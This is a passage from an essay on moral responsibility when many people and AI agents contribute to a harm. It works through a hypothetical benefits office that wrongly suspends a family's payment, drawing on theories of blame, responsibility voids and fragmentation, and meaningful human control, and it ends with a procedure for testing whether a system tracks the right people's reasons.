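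The degree of blame depends on whose knowledge goes into the calculation. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects. Relative to what the doctor knew, the degree of blame may be 0. A lawyer could argue that the medical literature described the side effects and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure first. Relative to what the doctor would then have known, the degree of blame is high. Suppose that the new name rule has raised the office's error rate to one in ten. The caseworker's degree of blame is 1/50 given what she believed, and 1/10 given what the integrator could have found out and told her. The lower figure is fairer to her, because it was not her job to ask another company what it had changed, but the formula gives no basis for choosing it because it doesn't take anyone's job into account.

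### "I had no choice"

Thompson advises against taking officials literally when they say they had no choice. They usually mean that they did not choose the options they had to decide between. In an example he borrows from Aristotle, a sea captain must either throw the cargo overboard or let the ship sink. The captain still makes a choice, and a sensible one. An investigator should therefore write down which options a person realistically had and judge the choice among those. Thompson suggests that government regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but that they had the authority to require the companies to spend more on safety to match the risk.

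Some people helped to create the constraint they complain about, and may have had more options in an earlier job or earlier in the same one. Dobel recounts Thompson's discussion of Abe Beame, who was mayor of New York during a fiscal crisis. Thompson does not blame Beame for what he had to do as mayor to control the crisis. But Beame had previously been the city's budget director and its controller, and Thompson gives him a large share of the blame for the accounting practices that brought the crisis on.

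### "I only advised" and "I followed procedure"

Thompson (2004), in *The Responsibility of Advisers*, rejects three arguments for the common assumption that advisers bear no responsibility for decisions somebody else makes. The arguments rest on causation, intention and the adviser's role, and each treats one feature of the relationship as the only test of responsibility. Thompson rejects them as they stand, but thinks each could contribute to a fuller account.

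The integrator's scoring agent has a good deal of influence over suspensions, because the caseworkers follow 98 per cent of its recommendations and rely on files that the integrator designed. The integrator could still say that the agent only recommends suspensions and that the caseworkers decide, as suppliers often describe their software as advisory.

People who follow a routine have a better excuse if they did not help create it. Dobel reports Thompson's view that those who help to formulate a routine remain responsible for it. People who know that a routine is doing harm and can change it are culpable if they don't. Those who know but cannot change it are still obliged to try to persuade others.

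Thompson is more generous towards the excuse "it's not my job", which he usually accepts because nobody can be culpable for every policy they might have influenced. Dobel discusses an exception, George Ball, an American official whose formal duties concerned Western Europe. Ball opposed the escalation of the Vietnam War, but when asked why he had not resigned over it, he said the war was not his job. President Johnson had made him a special adviser with a privileged part in deliberations on Vietnam, however, so his job title was a poor guide to what he could have done.

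### The people at the benefits office

When each file has one reviewer, the engineer's change and the caseworker's decision were both necessary for the lost payment, so each of them has a degree of responsibility of 1. The records agent also has degree 1, since the measure applies to parts of a program as readily as to people. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions, though they say that both seem necessary for moral questions. In their example, President Truman was without question partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but deciding whether he acted wrongly would also require considering what else he could have done. Their degree of blame takes knowledge into account but still omits duties and roles, so an investigator has to examine each person's excuses separately.

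The caseworker was the last person who could have stopped the letter, but she has good excuses. Nothing in the file marked the match as doubtful, she had less than five minutes to review it, and nobody had told her about the new name rule. She could not have spent longer on each file without leaving others unread. She would be more to blame if she had noticed several confused names that month and kept quiet, and less if she had complained about the workload.

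The engineer who loosened the name rule has much weaker excuses. A looser rule finds more genuine matches but also accepts more false ones, and someone who writes such rules should know that. The engineer could have realised that the agent would confuse some families with others without foreseeing this family's case. The engineer could also have tested the rule on the office's cases, or at least told the office about it. If the engineer asked for time to run a test and a manager refused, much of the responsibility passes to the manager. The engineer's colleagues who designed the files can say that they followed the office's specification, which is a fair excuse if they had no reason to expect many doubtful matches under the old rule.

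The data lead contributed to the rushed review but did not cause the confusion between the families. If the threshold had flagged 200 cases a day, the caseworkers would have had 9.6 minutes for each, and this caseworker might have compared the dates of birth. Because that is uncertain, the but-for test gives no firm answer, but the lower workload would have made the error easier to catch. The data lead knew from a trial run roughly how many cases the threshold would flag. The savings target narrowed the choice of threshold, but the data lead could still have warned the director that four people could not review so many files properly. The data lead has a better excuse for the untested name rule, because the integrator never mentioned it. That excuse would be weaker if the data lead was responsible for making sure the integrator reported its changes.

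When the director assigned four caseworkers, nobody had yet set the threshold, so nobody could have said how many cases would be flagged. A month later, the data lead could have told the director in one conversation. The director did not need to know anything about name matching to expect mistakes from people with so little time. The director also cannot treat the number of flags as an outside constraint, just as Beame could not treat the city's accounts as one, because the director's own savings target created the pressure to flag so many cases.

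The vendor's staff who released the model are harder to connect with the lost payment. Their model sometimes confuses similar names, but under the looser rule a different model might have combined the same two files. They had also published a warning about this weakness. Unless they knew the integrator was using the model to match names in benefit files, they can reasonably say "it's not my job."

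## When no individual meets the conditions of responsibility

The engineer who loosened the name rule has weak excuses, so someone investigating the lost payment could blame at least one person. With a few changes to the story, there might be nobody to blame. Suppose the integrator tests the new rule on thousands of the office's own cases, finds no families mistaken for one another, and tells the office about the change. The director hires enough caseworkers to give every file half an hour. The caseworker compares the dates of birth, but the two mothers have similar names and happen to share a date of birth. She lets the flag stand, and the family loses its payment.

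Everybody on the list now has a good excuse. The investigator could call the result an accident, or conclude that the office as a body is responsible although nobody who contributed is. Philosophers disagree about how often the second conclusion is right, and some doubt that it makes sense.

### Van de Poel's definition

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors equate the problem of many hands with the second conclusion. According to a review of their 2015 book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they think the problem occurs when it is reasonable to hold the collective morally responsible for an outcome but unreasonable to hold any individual responsible for it. This is narrower than Thompson's problem, which was the difficulty of identifying responsible individuals, who may well exist.

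Two of the co-authors, Neelke Doorn and Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist, have also written about the conditions of backward-looking responsibility. *Gone with the Wind*, a paper on contamination by genetically modified crops, draws five conditions from their work. A person is responsible only if, at least to some extent, they acted freely, had the capacity to act, could foresee the result, did something wrong, and caused the result. In the altered story, the caseworker and the engineer both helped to cause the lost payment, but neither did anything wrong or could have foreseen it.

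Climate change is the group's best-known example. Van de Poel and Sand (2023) write in *Responsibility beyond Control* that people seem at least collectively responsible for it, but that it would be odd to hold each person responsible for all of it, since no individual controls it all. Individuals do have smaller responsibilities, such as making a reasonable contribution and helping to bring about collective agreements. In a paper on the climate case, van de Poel and colleagues (2012) added that a gap in the distribution of responsibility is a problem only if it is morally problematic, which depends on why people want to distribute responsibility. It hardly matters that nobody is to blame if the aim is to compensate the family and the city pays, but it matters a great deal whether anybody has the job of protecting the next family if that is the aim.

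Some apparent gaps in responsibility come from using a test, such as the but-for test, that clears everyone when more people act than the result requires. Van de Poel and Sand discuss three people who, unaware of each other, each pour a portion of a substance into a lake, when two portions are enough to poison it. They think all three are equally responsible. They suggest it may be enough that a person's act would have made a difference in some scenario, but admit that this condition may be too weak.

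### A verdict that every member rejects

The philosopher Philip Pettit has a more stubborn case, the discursive dilemma. In the version that Duijf (2018), in *Responsibility Voids and Cooperation*, uses, three academics decide whether to give a colleague tenure. The university requires excellence in research, service and teaching. The committee votes on each requirement separately and awards tenure if all three get a majority. Suppose the members judge the candidate as follows:

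| | Excellent research? | Excellent service? | Excellent teaching? | Should get tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member thinks the candidate fails at least one requirement, so all three oppose tenure. But each requirement passes by two votes to one, so the committee awards tenure. With three members, this can happen only if there are at least three requirements, because each member has to reject one and no requirement can have more than one vote against it.

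The committee could instead vote directly on tenure and refuse it unanimously. Pettit prefers the separate votes because they make the group's decision follow from its stated reasons. Duijf notes that similar cases exist for every procedure that meets some intuitive requirements, so changing the procedure would not remove the difficulty altogether.

Pettit concludes that the committee itself is responsible for the award but that none of its members is, since all of them opposed it. He calls this a problem of "no hands". Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that such conclusions are "too quick". In their view, a person is responsible for an outcome if they chose autonomously, their conduct was a causal factor, and they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. The first member had such an opportunity because she could have voted against the candidate's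 research even though she admired it. Research would then have lost two votes to one, and the committee would have refused tenure.

This reply works only if it is reasonable to expect members to vote against their own judgment. Pettit assumes it isn't, while Braham and van Hees think it is and call the supposed gap a normative void because it exists only if a moral rule forbids such votes. Their reply seems unconvincing where other people rely on the separate answers. A university may want to know what the committee thought of the research, and a benefits office needs its reviewers to report what they found. But members can often vote honestly and point out, before the decision is final, that nobody agrees with it. If they noticed the conflict and kept quiet, they are responsible after all.

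Duijf instead looks for who made the mistake. If the candidate's research was in fact poor, the first and third members are the most blameworthy, because they judged it excellent. They would escape blame only if their mistake was reasonable.

### Two friends who fail to meet

Braham and van Hees accept that voids can occur in other situations. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, they describe two friends who have arranged to meet but forgot to say where. Grand Central Station and Café Central are equally likely, and neither friend can find out where the other is going. One goes to the station and the other to the café.

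Each friend is a cause of the failure, because either could have prevented it by going to the other place. To decide whether the friends are also responsible, Braham and van Hees use "avoidance potential", the probability that an act will not help to cause the result, given what the person expects others to do. A person is responsible for a result if they helped to cause it and had an alternative with a higher avoidance potential.

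The friend who went to the station had an avoidance potential of 1/2, since there was an even chance that the other would be there too. It would also have been 1/2 at the café, so she had no better option, and neither did he. Both are responsible for going where they went, but nobody is responsible for their failure to meet.

The friends could have agreed on a place when they made the appointment. The void appears only if the model starts after they forgot. Braham and van Hees recognise in their 2009 paper that the choice of model determines whose behaviour is judged. They mention a puzzle about a neighbour who promises to water a plant but doesn't. The plant would also have survived if the Queen of England had watered it, but nobody includes her in the model. An investigator who leaves out an early decision, or the person who should have made it, can create a void by mistake.

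Some failures of coordination are more harmful than a missed appointment. Braham and van Hees cite the economist Samuel Bowles, who describes a sharecropping arrangement in India with the structure of a coordination game and argues that it is one of the sources of poverty.

### The choice between voids and fragmentation

An organization might want a procedure under which somebody is always responsible. Braham and van Hees proved that such a procedure has a drawback. In their example, an economics department has to choose between Alice, Ben and Charlie. Alice and Ben are social choice theorists and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, and the chair breaks it by voting for Ben.

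The member who voted for Alice helped bring about the tie, and so helped appoint a social choice theorist. She could have made that less likely by voting for Charlie, so she is responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist. But she is not responsible for the appointment of a man, since a vote for Alice was the best way to avoid it. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the appointment of a man but not of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result. This is fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of one result.

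The theorem uses a few more exact terms:

- A feature is anything that is true of the actual outcome and false of some other possible outcome, such as "a man got the job".
- A void is a feature for which nobody is responsible. A procedure is complete if it can never produce a void.
- A procedure is uniform if it can never fragment responsibility, so that everyone who is responsible for anything is responsible for the same features.
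- A dictator is a person who can force any possible outcome, whatever the others do.

According to the theorem, every procedure that is both complete and uniform has a dictator. A procedure without a dictator can therefore exclude voids only if it allows fragmentation.

The proof starts with a procedure that is complete, meaning that somebody is responsible for each feature of the result, and uniform, meaning that everyone who is responsible for any feature is responsible for the same ones. Anyone who is responsible at all is therefore responsible for the whole result.

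A person backs Alice if they choose the act most likely to make them a cause of her appointment. Braham and van Hees assume that this person also does the most they can to avoid contributing to her rejection. If Alice loses, her backers are therefore not responsible for her rejection. Since her rejection is one feature of the result, they are not responsible for any of it. Only people who backed the winner can be responsible, so to avoid a void, the winner must always have a backer. If everyone backs Alice, she therefore has to win.

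The longest part of the proof shows that if a group gets Alice appointed while everyone else backs other candidates, it can force her appointment whatever the others do. With that in hand, take the smallest group that can force Alice's appointment, and suppose it has more than one member. One member now switches to Ben, while everyone outside the group backs Charlie:

1. If Charlie wins, the outsiders can force his appointment. That is impossible, because the group can force Alice's.
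2. If Alice wins, the rest of the group can force her appointment without the member who switched. That is also impossible, because the group was the smallest that could.
3. So Ben wins, and the member who switched can force his appointment alone.

Next, this member goes back to Alice and everyone else backs Charlie. Charlie cannot win, because the others could then force his appointment while one person can force Ben's. So Alice wins, and one person can force her appointment alone. The smallest group therefore has one member. The same is true for every candidate, and no two people can force different appointments, so one person can force any candidate's appointment.

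### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires at least three possible outcomes and a finite number of people, acts and outcomes. In the model, people act autonomously, and all their alternatives are reasonable. They know which results their combined acts would produce, but not what the others will do. The model also assumes that only individuals can be responsible. In real organizations, people often don't know what their combined acts would produce. The caseworkers, for example, did not even know that the name rule had changed.

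The theorem also treats every feature as relevant, even trivial ones such as the new lecturer's baldness, for which a void would not matter. Braham and van Hees answer that their proof does not use every feature, so voids are unlikely to be limited to trivial ones, but they leave identifying which features cause the problem to later work. They also concede that it may be hard to say when their assumption about backing a candidate holds.

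Most importantly for practice, the theorem guarantees only that some combination of acts produces a void or fragmentation, and that combination might never be chosen. Braham and van Hees give an abstract example that could describe three supervisors of the letters agent. Any one of them can stop the letters. If nobody does, any one of them can order a manual review, and the letters go out only if all three approve. Suppose all three approve, each certain that the others will. Each is responsible for every feature of the result, because each could have stopped the letters or ordered a review. There is no dictator, since nobody can force the letters out alone, and this combination of acts produces no void or fragmentation.

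But if one supervisor unexpectedly orders a review, then by the same definitions that supervisor is responsible for the whole result, while the other two are responsible only for the fact that nobody stopped the letters.

### A dictator has more power than a commander

The power to change or stop a function is much weaker than a dictator's power in the theorem. Someone with a stop button can force only one outcome, stopping the function. The director of the benefits office can switch off the letters agent, add caseworkers and change the savings target, but cannot make the public registers accurate or make a tired reviewer notice a wrong date.

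An organization can therefore have somebody in command without having a dictator, and the theorem is no argument for appointing a dictator. Braham and van Hees reject dictators on other grounds: a single decision-maker could not run most of social life, and groups would lose the knowledge and representation that other participants bring. The theorem also means that appointing a commander will not make everyone equally to blame for the same things. It can make one person answerable for the whole result, but that is a different kind of responsibility from the one in the theorem.

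Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than voids, because if somebody is responsible for a serious harm, somebody has a reason to prevent it from happening again. They mention the Bhopal gas leak and the Volkswagen emissions scandal as cases in which a void would let managers escape blame.

Fragmentation creates its own problems. If one person is responsible for a wrong file and another for a hurried review, somebody has to judge which matters more, and both can dispute the answer. It can also seem unfair when people with the same role and influence receive different shares of blame. Fragmentation can even make people responsible for outcomes they oppose. In Braham and van Hees's account of the 2000 American presidential election, people who voted for Ralph Nader in Florida and New Hampshire were responsible for George W. Bush's victory, even though most of them strongly disagreed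 with him, because they could have made his victory less likely by voting for Al Gore.

When people have different jobs, a fragmented account of what they did is often accurate. Fragmentation becomes dangerous when each person can explain one feature and nobody has to put the explanations together.

### When cooperation produces voids

Duijf defines a void more strictly, as a case in which a group is collectively responsible for a result but none of its members is individually responsible. Whether this can happen depends on how the members should have been thinking. In a competitive situation, each member asks "What should I do?" In a cooperative one, the members first ask "What should we do?", and then each chooses the act most likely to help achieve it.

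Duijf argues that competitive situations never produce responsibility voids. If the people involved were right to pursue their own aims, they did not form a group that anyone could hold responsible. If they should have been cooperating, those who thought only of themselves are to blame. This result depends largely on how Duijf defines a void. When several companies each pursue a legitimate business and a family loses its income, there can still be a void in Braham and van Hees's sense, even if there is none in Duijf's.

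Cooperative groups can produce responsibility voids in two ways. The first comes from uncertainty about the world. Suppose Ann and Bob have to agree before a candidate can get tenure. Ann thinks the candidate's research is excellent and Bob thinks it is poor, so they reach no decision and the university loses an excellent researcher. Bob is to blame for the mistake unless he had good grounds for his opinion, for instance because he had read the candidate's CV carefully. If he had good grounds, nobody is to blame.

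The second comes from uncertainty about the other members. Clarice has the ball in a football match and can pass it to the left or the right of her team-mate Devin. Either pass would work if Devin ran to the same side, but they have no time to talk. She passes left, he runs right, and the team loses. Clarice can complain that Devin should have foreseen her pass, but he can complain with equal justification that she should have foreseen his run.

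The same thing could happen to the benefits office. Suppose its staff and the tax office's staff discover late on a Friday that their systems write dates in different formats. Either side can switch to the other's format before Monday, but they cannot reach each other, so switching is as good a choice for each side as not switching. Both switch, so the formats still differ, and on Monday the records agent misreads hundreds of dates of birth.

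An agreement or a well-known custom would have prevented this. In most offices somebody could have arranged one, even if only an emergency telephone number, so the investigator should ask whose job that was before accepting that there is a responsibility void.

In all of Duijf's voids, somebody had a false but justified belief. Duijf thinks that experts' judgments are usually justified and laypeople's usually are not, so a committee of experts is more likely to produce a void than a committee of amateurs. By the same reasoning, better tests give people who rely on software a better excuse when it fails. Duijf suggests that society might demand stronger grounds for such beliefs where a void would be serious.

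### Holding the organization responsible

When no individual in a group is responsible, one response is to hold the group itself responsible. Peter French argued that corporations can be moral agents, and Christian List and Philip Pettit have developed a theory of groups as agents. Pettit also argues on practical grounds that if groups could never be responsible, their members could arrange their work so that no individual was responsible either, and then do as they liked.

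*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* explains that collective responsibility can mean either that several individuals each bear some responsibility or that a collective agent, such as an organization, does. Only the second could fill a void, but Braham and van Hees warn in their 2009 paper that a group's blame can then fall on members who had nothing to do with the harm. Thompson's objection to blaming only the organization is strongest when investigators do so to avoid looking for individuals. In the altered story, the investigators have looked and found nobody to blame, but individuals would still bear many of the consequences and have to carry out the repairs.

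Collective responsibility also requires a collective, and the vendor, the integrator and the benefits office are separate organizations linked by contracts. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that when a merely random collection of people fails to act, there is no entity to hold responsible beyond the individuals who each failed to do their part. Van de Poel and his co-authors count more groups as collectives. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they include groups without a shared aim if their members can reasonably be expected to organize themselves to avoid harm. The three organizations probably qualify, since they already work together and could easily set up a joint procedure for testing changes. But they would then be responsible mainly for failing to organize, and each has people who could have proposed such a procedure.

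Another suggestion is to hold the AI system responsible. List has argued that some AI systems may be similar enough to group agents to bear a form of moral and legal responsibility. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* makes the more limited claim that it can be fitting to attribute bad qualities to an AI system because of its conduct. On this view, the records agent might deserve to be called careless. The paper assumes that this is only one kind of blameworthiness, and it is not the kind the family most needs. The agent cannot repay the family or change the office's procedures on its own authority.

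### Whether the gap exists, and whether to welcome it

Other philosophers would not try to fill the gap. Daniel Tigard denies that there is one. According to Danaher's summary in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Tigard argues that if people can trace a machine's behaviour to a responsible human, that human is responsible. If they cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame, then there was never a fitting target, and it is a mistake to demand one.

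This is a good reply to someone who insists that every harm must have a culprit, but a much weaker one to someone who wants an explanation. Van de Poel and Sand point out that it can be right to ask a person to account for something before anyone knows whether they controlled it. If you suddenly slap someone during a conversation, they can appropriately ask why, even if you turn out to have a condition that causes seizures and are not to blame. You should also call a doctor if you have hurt them. The family can likewise ask the office what happened and expect its money back, even if everyone acted reasonably.

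*Mele's Digital Zygote* discusses a related test, proposed by the philosopher Peter Königs, for separating real responsibility gaps from false ones. Under this test, a gap can arise only if the harm did not come from carelessness or malice. If developers neglected obvious precautions, they are responsible and there is no gap. The paper adds that this argument from negligence relies on foresight, which may be hard to establish for a neural network.

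Danaher accepts that there are responsibility gaps and argues that people should welcome some of them. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which two moral duties conflict and no decision satisfies both. A doctor with two dying patients and the means to save only one cannot avoid failing somebody. People can pretend that such a choice is easy, accept the distress of making it, or pass both the choice and the distress to someone else. A machine can take over the choice without suffering, but this spares people the distress only if they also stop treating themselves as responsible for it.

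Danaher accepts delegating a choice to a machine only if the choice is tragic, the machine is reliable and takes the conflicting values into account, and people still make enough hard choices to stay practiced in moral judgment. Ezio Di Nucci has raised a serious objection. Hospital managers who let a program divide their budget chose to do so, and they seem as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that people can be blameless for delegating a choice even when they could not be blameless for making it themselves, and that it is often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice.

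His reply is convincing about blame but less so about the duty to monitor the program. Managers who hand over a budget to the program can still see which patients lose treatment and can stop using it. Danaher also discusses the risk that people will use a machine to obscure their own part in a harm, which other writers call agency laundering. If an organization could declare its own responsibility gaps welcome, it would have an incentive to find many of them.

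His argument would not apply to the lost payment in any case, because nobody at the office faced a conflict between a duty to pay this family and a duty to withhold the money. It would at least apply if the office ran an emergency fund that could help only fifty of eighty desperate families.

### Applying the result to the benefits office

In the original story, there is no responsibility void for the lost payment as a whole, but responsibility is fragmented. The engineer is responsible for the other family's wages being in the file, while the data lead and the director are responsible for the reviewer having so little time. Asking who is responsible for each feature is more useful than asking only "Who is responsible?", because an investigator who does the latter will get an argument about which of them matters most.

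The missing warning about the doubtful match may still look like a void, because the files' designers followed the office's specification and the list has no row for the person who wrote that specification. Until the investigator finds out who that person was and what they knew, the apparent void may be due only to the incomplete list.

The altered story differs because the list is complete and every excuse is valid. The office took the precautions that anyone could reasonably expect of it, so this may not be a case of many hands by van de Poel's definition. The office as a body does not seem to be to blame for a coincidence that it would have missed even with its best efforts, though it still owes the family their money and an explanation.

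The excuses also last only until the family complains. The office then knows that two claimants can share a similar name and a date of birth, and somebody needs the forward-looking responsibility for preventing a repetition. On an account that Van de Poel and Sand take from the political theorist Robert Goodin, this person has to make sure that a process exists to bring about the right result, check from time to time that it still works, and change it if it doesn't. At the office, this might mean adding an address check, looking at a sample of matches every month, and having the authority to suspend the name rule. If the office gives nobody this job and a second family loses its payment in the same way, the investigator will easily find someone to blame.

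## Testing whether the system follows the right people's reasons

Whoever has to prevent the next mistaken suspension can't rely on old cases alone, because the next mistake may have a different cause. They also need to know what the benefits office would do if a family's circumstances or the rules were different. The tracking condition of meaningful human control covers this, because it requires the whole system, caseworkers as well as software, to respond to the right people's reasons and to the facts.

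### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based the condition on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they have guidance control over it. Guidance control has two conditions.

The first condition concerns the process that leads the person to act. This process must be moderately responsive to reasons, which means that in a broad enough range of circumstances it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. A man with agoraphobia may see someone collapse in the street and recognise that he ought to help, yet be unable to leave the house. Because he cannot act on that reason, he is not responsible for staying inside.

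The second condition is that the process must be the person's own. They must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may judge them for it, and they must have suitable evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin meets this condition, because they know they chose a random method and can't blame the coin. A brainwashed person does not meet it, even if their behaviour responds very well to reasons, because those reasons are somebody else's.

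Fischer and Ravizza were mainly writing about a single mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the process to include the machines and organizations through which people act. The first condition became the tracking condition, and the second became the tracing condition, which requires a person who understands the system and answers for it.

### What would have happened otherwise

To define responsiveness more precisely, they borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you watch Federer beat Nadal in the Wimbledon final, then switch off the television. Rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final instead. Play later resumes, and Federer wins again. Your belief that he is this year's champion is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, because you would have believed it even if he had lost.

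According to Nozick, a person knows something only if four conditions hold:

1. It is true.
2. The person believes it.
3. If it were not true, the person would not believe it.
4. If it were true, the person would believe it.

The last two are subjunctive conditionals, which say what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. The Wimbledon belief fails the third condition. In the same way, to track the presence of children, a targeting system would have to report them if they were there and not if they weren't. A long record of correct reports is not enough, because the system may have been right for a reason that won't hold next time.

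Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but it did so by responding to snow, which was behind most of the wolves and none of the huskies. A single photograph of a husky in the snow would have revealed the fault, while more photographs of the same kind would not have. The records agent at the benefits office has a similar fault, since it responds to names instead of identities.

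A system has to track reasons as well as facts. If the wages in a family's file belong to another family, that fact means the office should pay. If the city council raises the amount families may earn before they lose the benefit, the office should stop flagging families below the new limit, even though nothing about those families has changed. The office could fail by applying the new limit to another family's wages or last year's limit to accurate ones.

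### Proximal and distal reasons

One act can follow several reasons at once. A driver may turn right to leave the motorway, to get home, and to be in bed early enough to work well the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange such reasons on a scale. Proximal reasons, such as an intention to brake now, are close to a single act and usually simple. Distal reasons, such as plans, values and the duties of a role, are further from the act and more complex.

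They started from the traffic psychologist John Michon's division of driving into planning a trip, choosing manoeuvres and operating the controls. They added a level for norms and values above planning, and included people other than the driver. Drivers typically have the more proximal reasons, while governments have the more distal ones, which they express through laws. Only the relative order of the reasons matters, so someone on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars still has a proximal reason, even if the vehicle turns fourteen minutes later.

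People can achieve a distal aim without controlling anything proximal. A train passenger who plans to be home by six doesn't control the speed or the route. It is more dangerous when a system responds to proximal instructions but not to distal aims, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate with a fatal crash in 2016. A Tesla was in "autopilot" mode when its sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The car hit the lorry, and the Tesla's driver was killed. The car would have responded to any proximal instruction, so it would have stopped if the driver had braked in time. But it was not designed to detect that his plan to arrive safely conflicted with leaving the driving to a system that couldn't detect the lorry. Nor was it designed to slow down and stop in the emergency lane after he ignored its warnings.

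An AI agent can fail to follow a distal reason even when each of its decisions is sound. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that manages the correspondence of a research-group leader. It declines a meeting only when it has a good reason, because the slot is taken or the topic is marginal. Over a week, however, most of the refusals go to students, whose requests tend to come at short notice. The group leader is committed to mentoring her students and would reject this pattern if she saw it, but she could not see it from any individual refusal.

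### Whose reasons count

The people behind the lost payment wanted different things. The integrator's engineer wanted to find misspelled names, the data lead wanted enough flags to meet the savings target, and the director wanted the savings. The caseworker wanted to finish her files without stopping the wrong payments. The council that created the benefit wanted families who qualify for it to receive it.

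The definition of tracking requires a system to follow human reasons but does not specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control even if it does not always follow its operator, provided that it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of someone else in the chain, such as a designer or a legislator. This sensibly answers people who think only the operator can be in control. But the condition becomes easier to meet as more people are involved, since someone in the chain probably wanted roughly what the system did.

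The result of the test then depends on which reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this is a moral question on which people can disagree. In their example, an automated car should obey all the traffic rules that public authorities make and sometimes follow unwritten conventions, but possibly not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them.

A similar order is reasonable for a public office. The council's reasons set the limits, and the director may look for savings within them. The savings target can justify checking more payments, but never stopping payments to a family that qualifies. The data lead and the engineer may choose any method that respects the council's and the director's reasons, and the caseworker's judgment counts within a single file. The proximity scale cannot produce this order because it ranks reasons by their closeness to an act, not by their authority.

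Researchers can avoid the question of whose reasons matter by studying one person. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) accepts that control over an automated car may be spread among the government, regulators, manufacturers and the driver, but examines only the driver. This is a reasonable start for research on cars. An investigator at the benefits office, however, would have to decide whose reasons matter before choosing one person to study.

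### What people want and what they have reason to do

After choosing the person, the tester must decide what counts as that person's reason. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes two meanings of the word. A motivating reason is a consideration that leads someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

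Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write mostly about intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake, because theories such as Fischer and Ravizza's are meant to distinguish people who control their actions from people who do not. A drug addict has motivating reasons, such as a strong desire for the drug and a belief that it will produce a high, but she lacks the ability to act on her good reasons to stop. If the tracking condition gets its plausibility from these theories, it should require systems to respond to normative reasons.

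In the case of the lost payment, the caseworker let the flag stand because she believed the family had hidden some wages, and the letters agent did what she wanted. The system followed her motivating reason. But the wages belonged to another family. That was a normative reason to pay, and neither she nor the agents responded to it.

Philosophers who hold that all reasons depend on a person's motives could resist the argument. Veluwenkamp replies that many of them mean the motives people would have under ideal conditions. On that view, a system that followed people's actual motives would still be following the wrong thing.

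His argument raises a problem for the tracking condition. On many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a normative reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If the family's hardship is a reason to pay them, it is a reason for the director, the data lead, the engineer and the caseworker alike. A system that responds to that hardship does not follow one person's reasons more than another's, so we cannot use tracking to tell who is in control.

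Veluwenkamp sees three ways supporters of the tracking condition could respond. They could deny that reasons are shared in this way, which would rule out several popular moral theories. They could go back to motivating reasons and look for a new justification. Or, as he prefers, they could use tracking only to check that a system responds to good reasons, and use the tracing condition to determine who is responsible.

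Baum and colleagues, who want people to set an AI agent's rules in advance, reply that reasons belong to people through their roles. The group leader has a particular commitment to these students because she supervises them, though everyone may have some reason to care about students. An agent that follows this commitment follows her reasons. Baum and colleagues accept that the theory therefore applies only where someone holds such a role.

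The reply works well for one group leader with one agent. It is less helpful at the benefits office, where the director, the data lead and the engineer all have jobs that give them a reason to avoid stopping the wrong payments. Roles narrow down whose reason it might be, but not to one person. Veluwenkamp's third option is therefore safer for an investigator dealing with many hands.

### Serving a bad purpose

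A system can meet the tracking condition and still be used to do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that her autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, in an unlawful attack that gains her a military advantage. The weapon does not respond to many important moral reasons, but it does respond to her reasons and to the features of the battlefield that matter for her plan. She is in control of it, which is part of why she is culpable. In their view, meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

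The director of the benefits office could similarly order the agents to flag families who seem unlikely to appeal. If the agents obeyed, they would track the director's reasons perfectly, and the director would be to blame.

Veluwenkamp's version of the condition seems to lead to a different verdict, because no normative reason supports either the attack or the order. A tester can avoid this dispute by recording both whose instructions change the system's behaviour and whether that behaviour follows the reasons that ought to govern the function. The corrupt director's office would do well on the first and badly on the second.

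### A procedure for testing tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, so it is not enough that it happens to respond. Somebody has to be able to show it. The subjunctive conditionals suggest how, since each one predicts what the system would do if one thing were different:

1. Name each reason, its owner, and the rule or role that makes it relevant.
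2. Write down what the system should do when a particular fact or instruction holds, and what it should do when it doesn't.
3. Prepare pairs of cases that differ only in that fact or instruction, and put them through the whole function, including the human reviewers.
4. Record what happens at each stage. Run some cases twice without changing anything, to see how much the behaviour varies by itself.
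5. Compare the results with a threshold set before the test.

The tester should also change details that should not matter, such as the snow behind a husky in a photo, and check that the system's behaviour stays the same.

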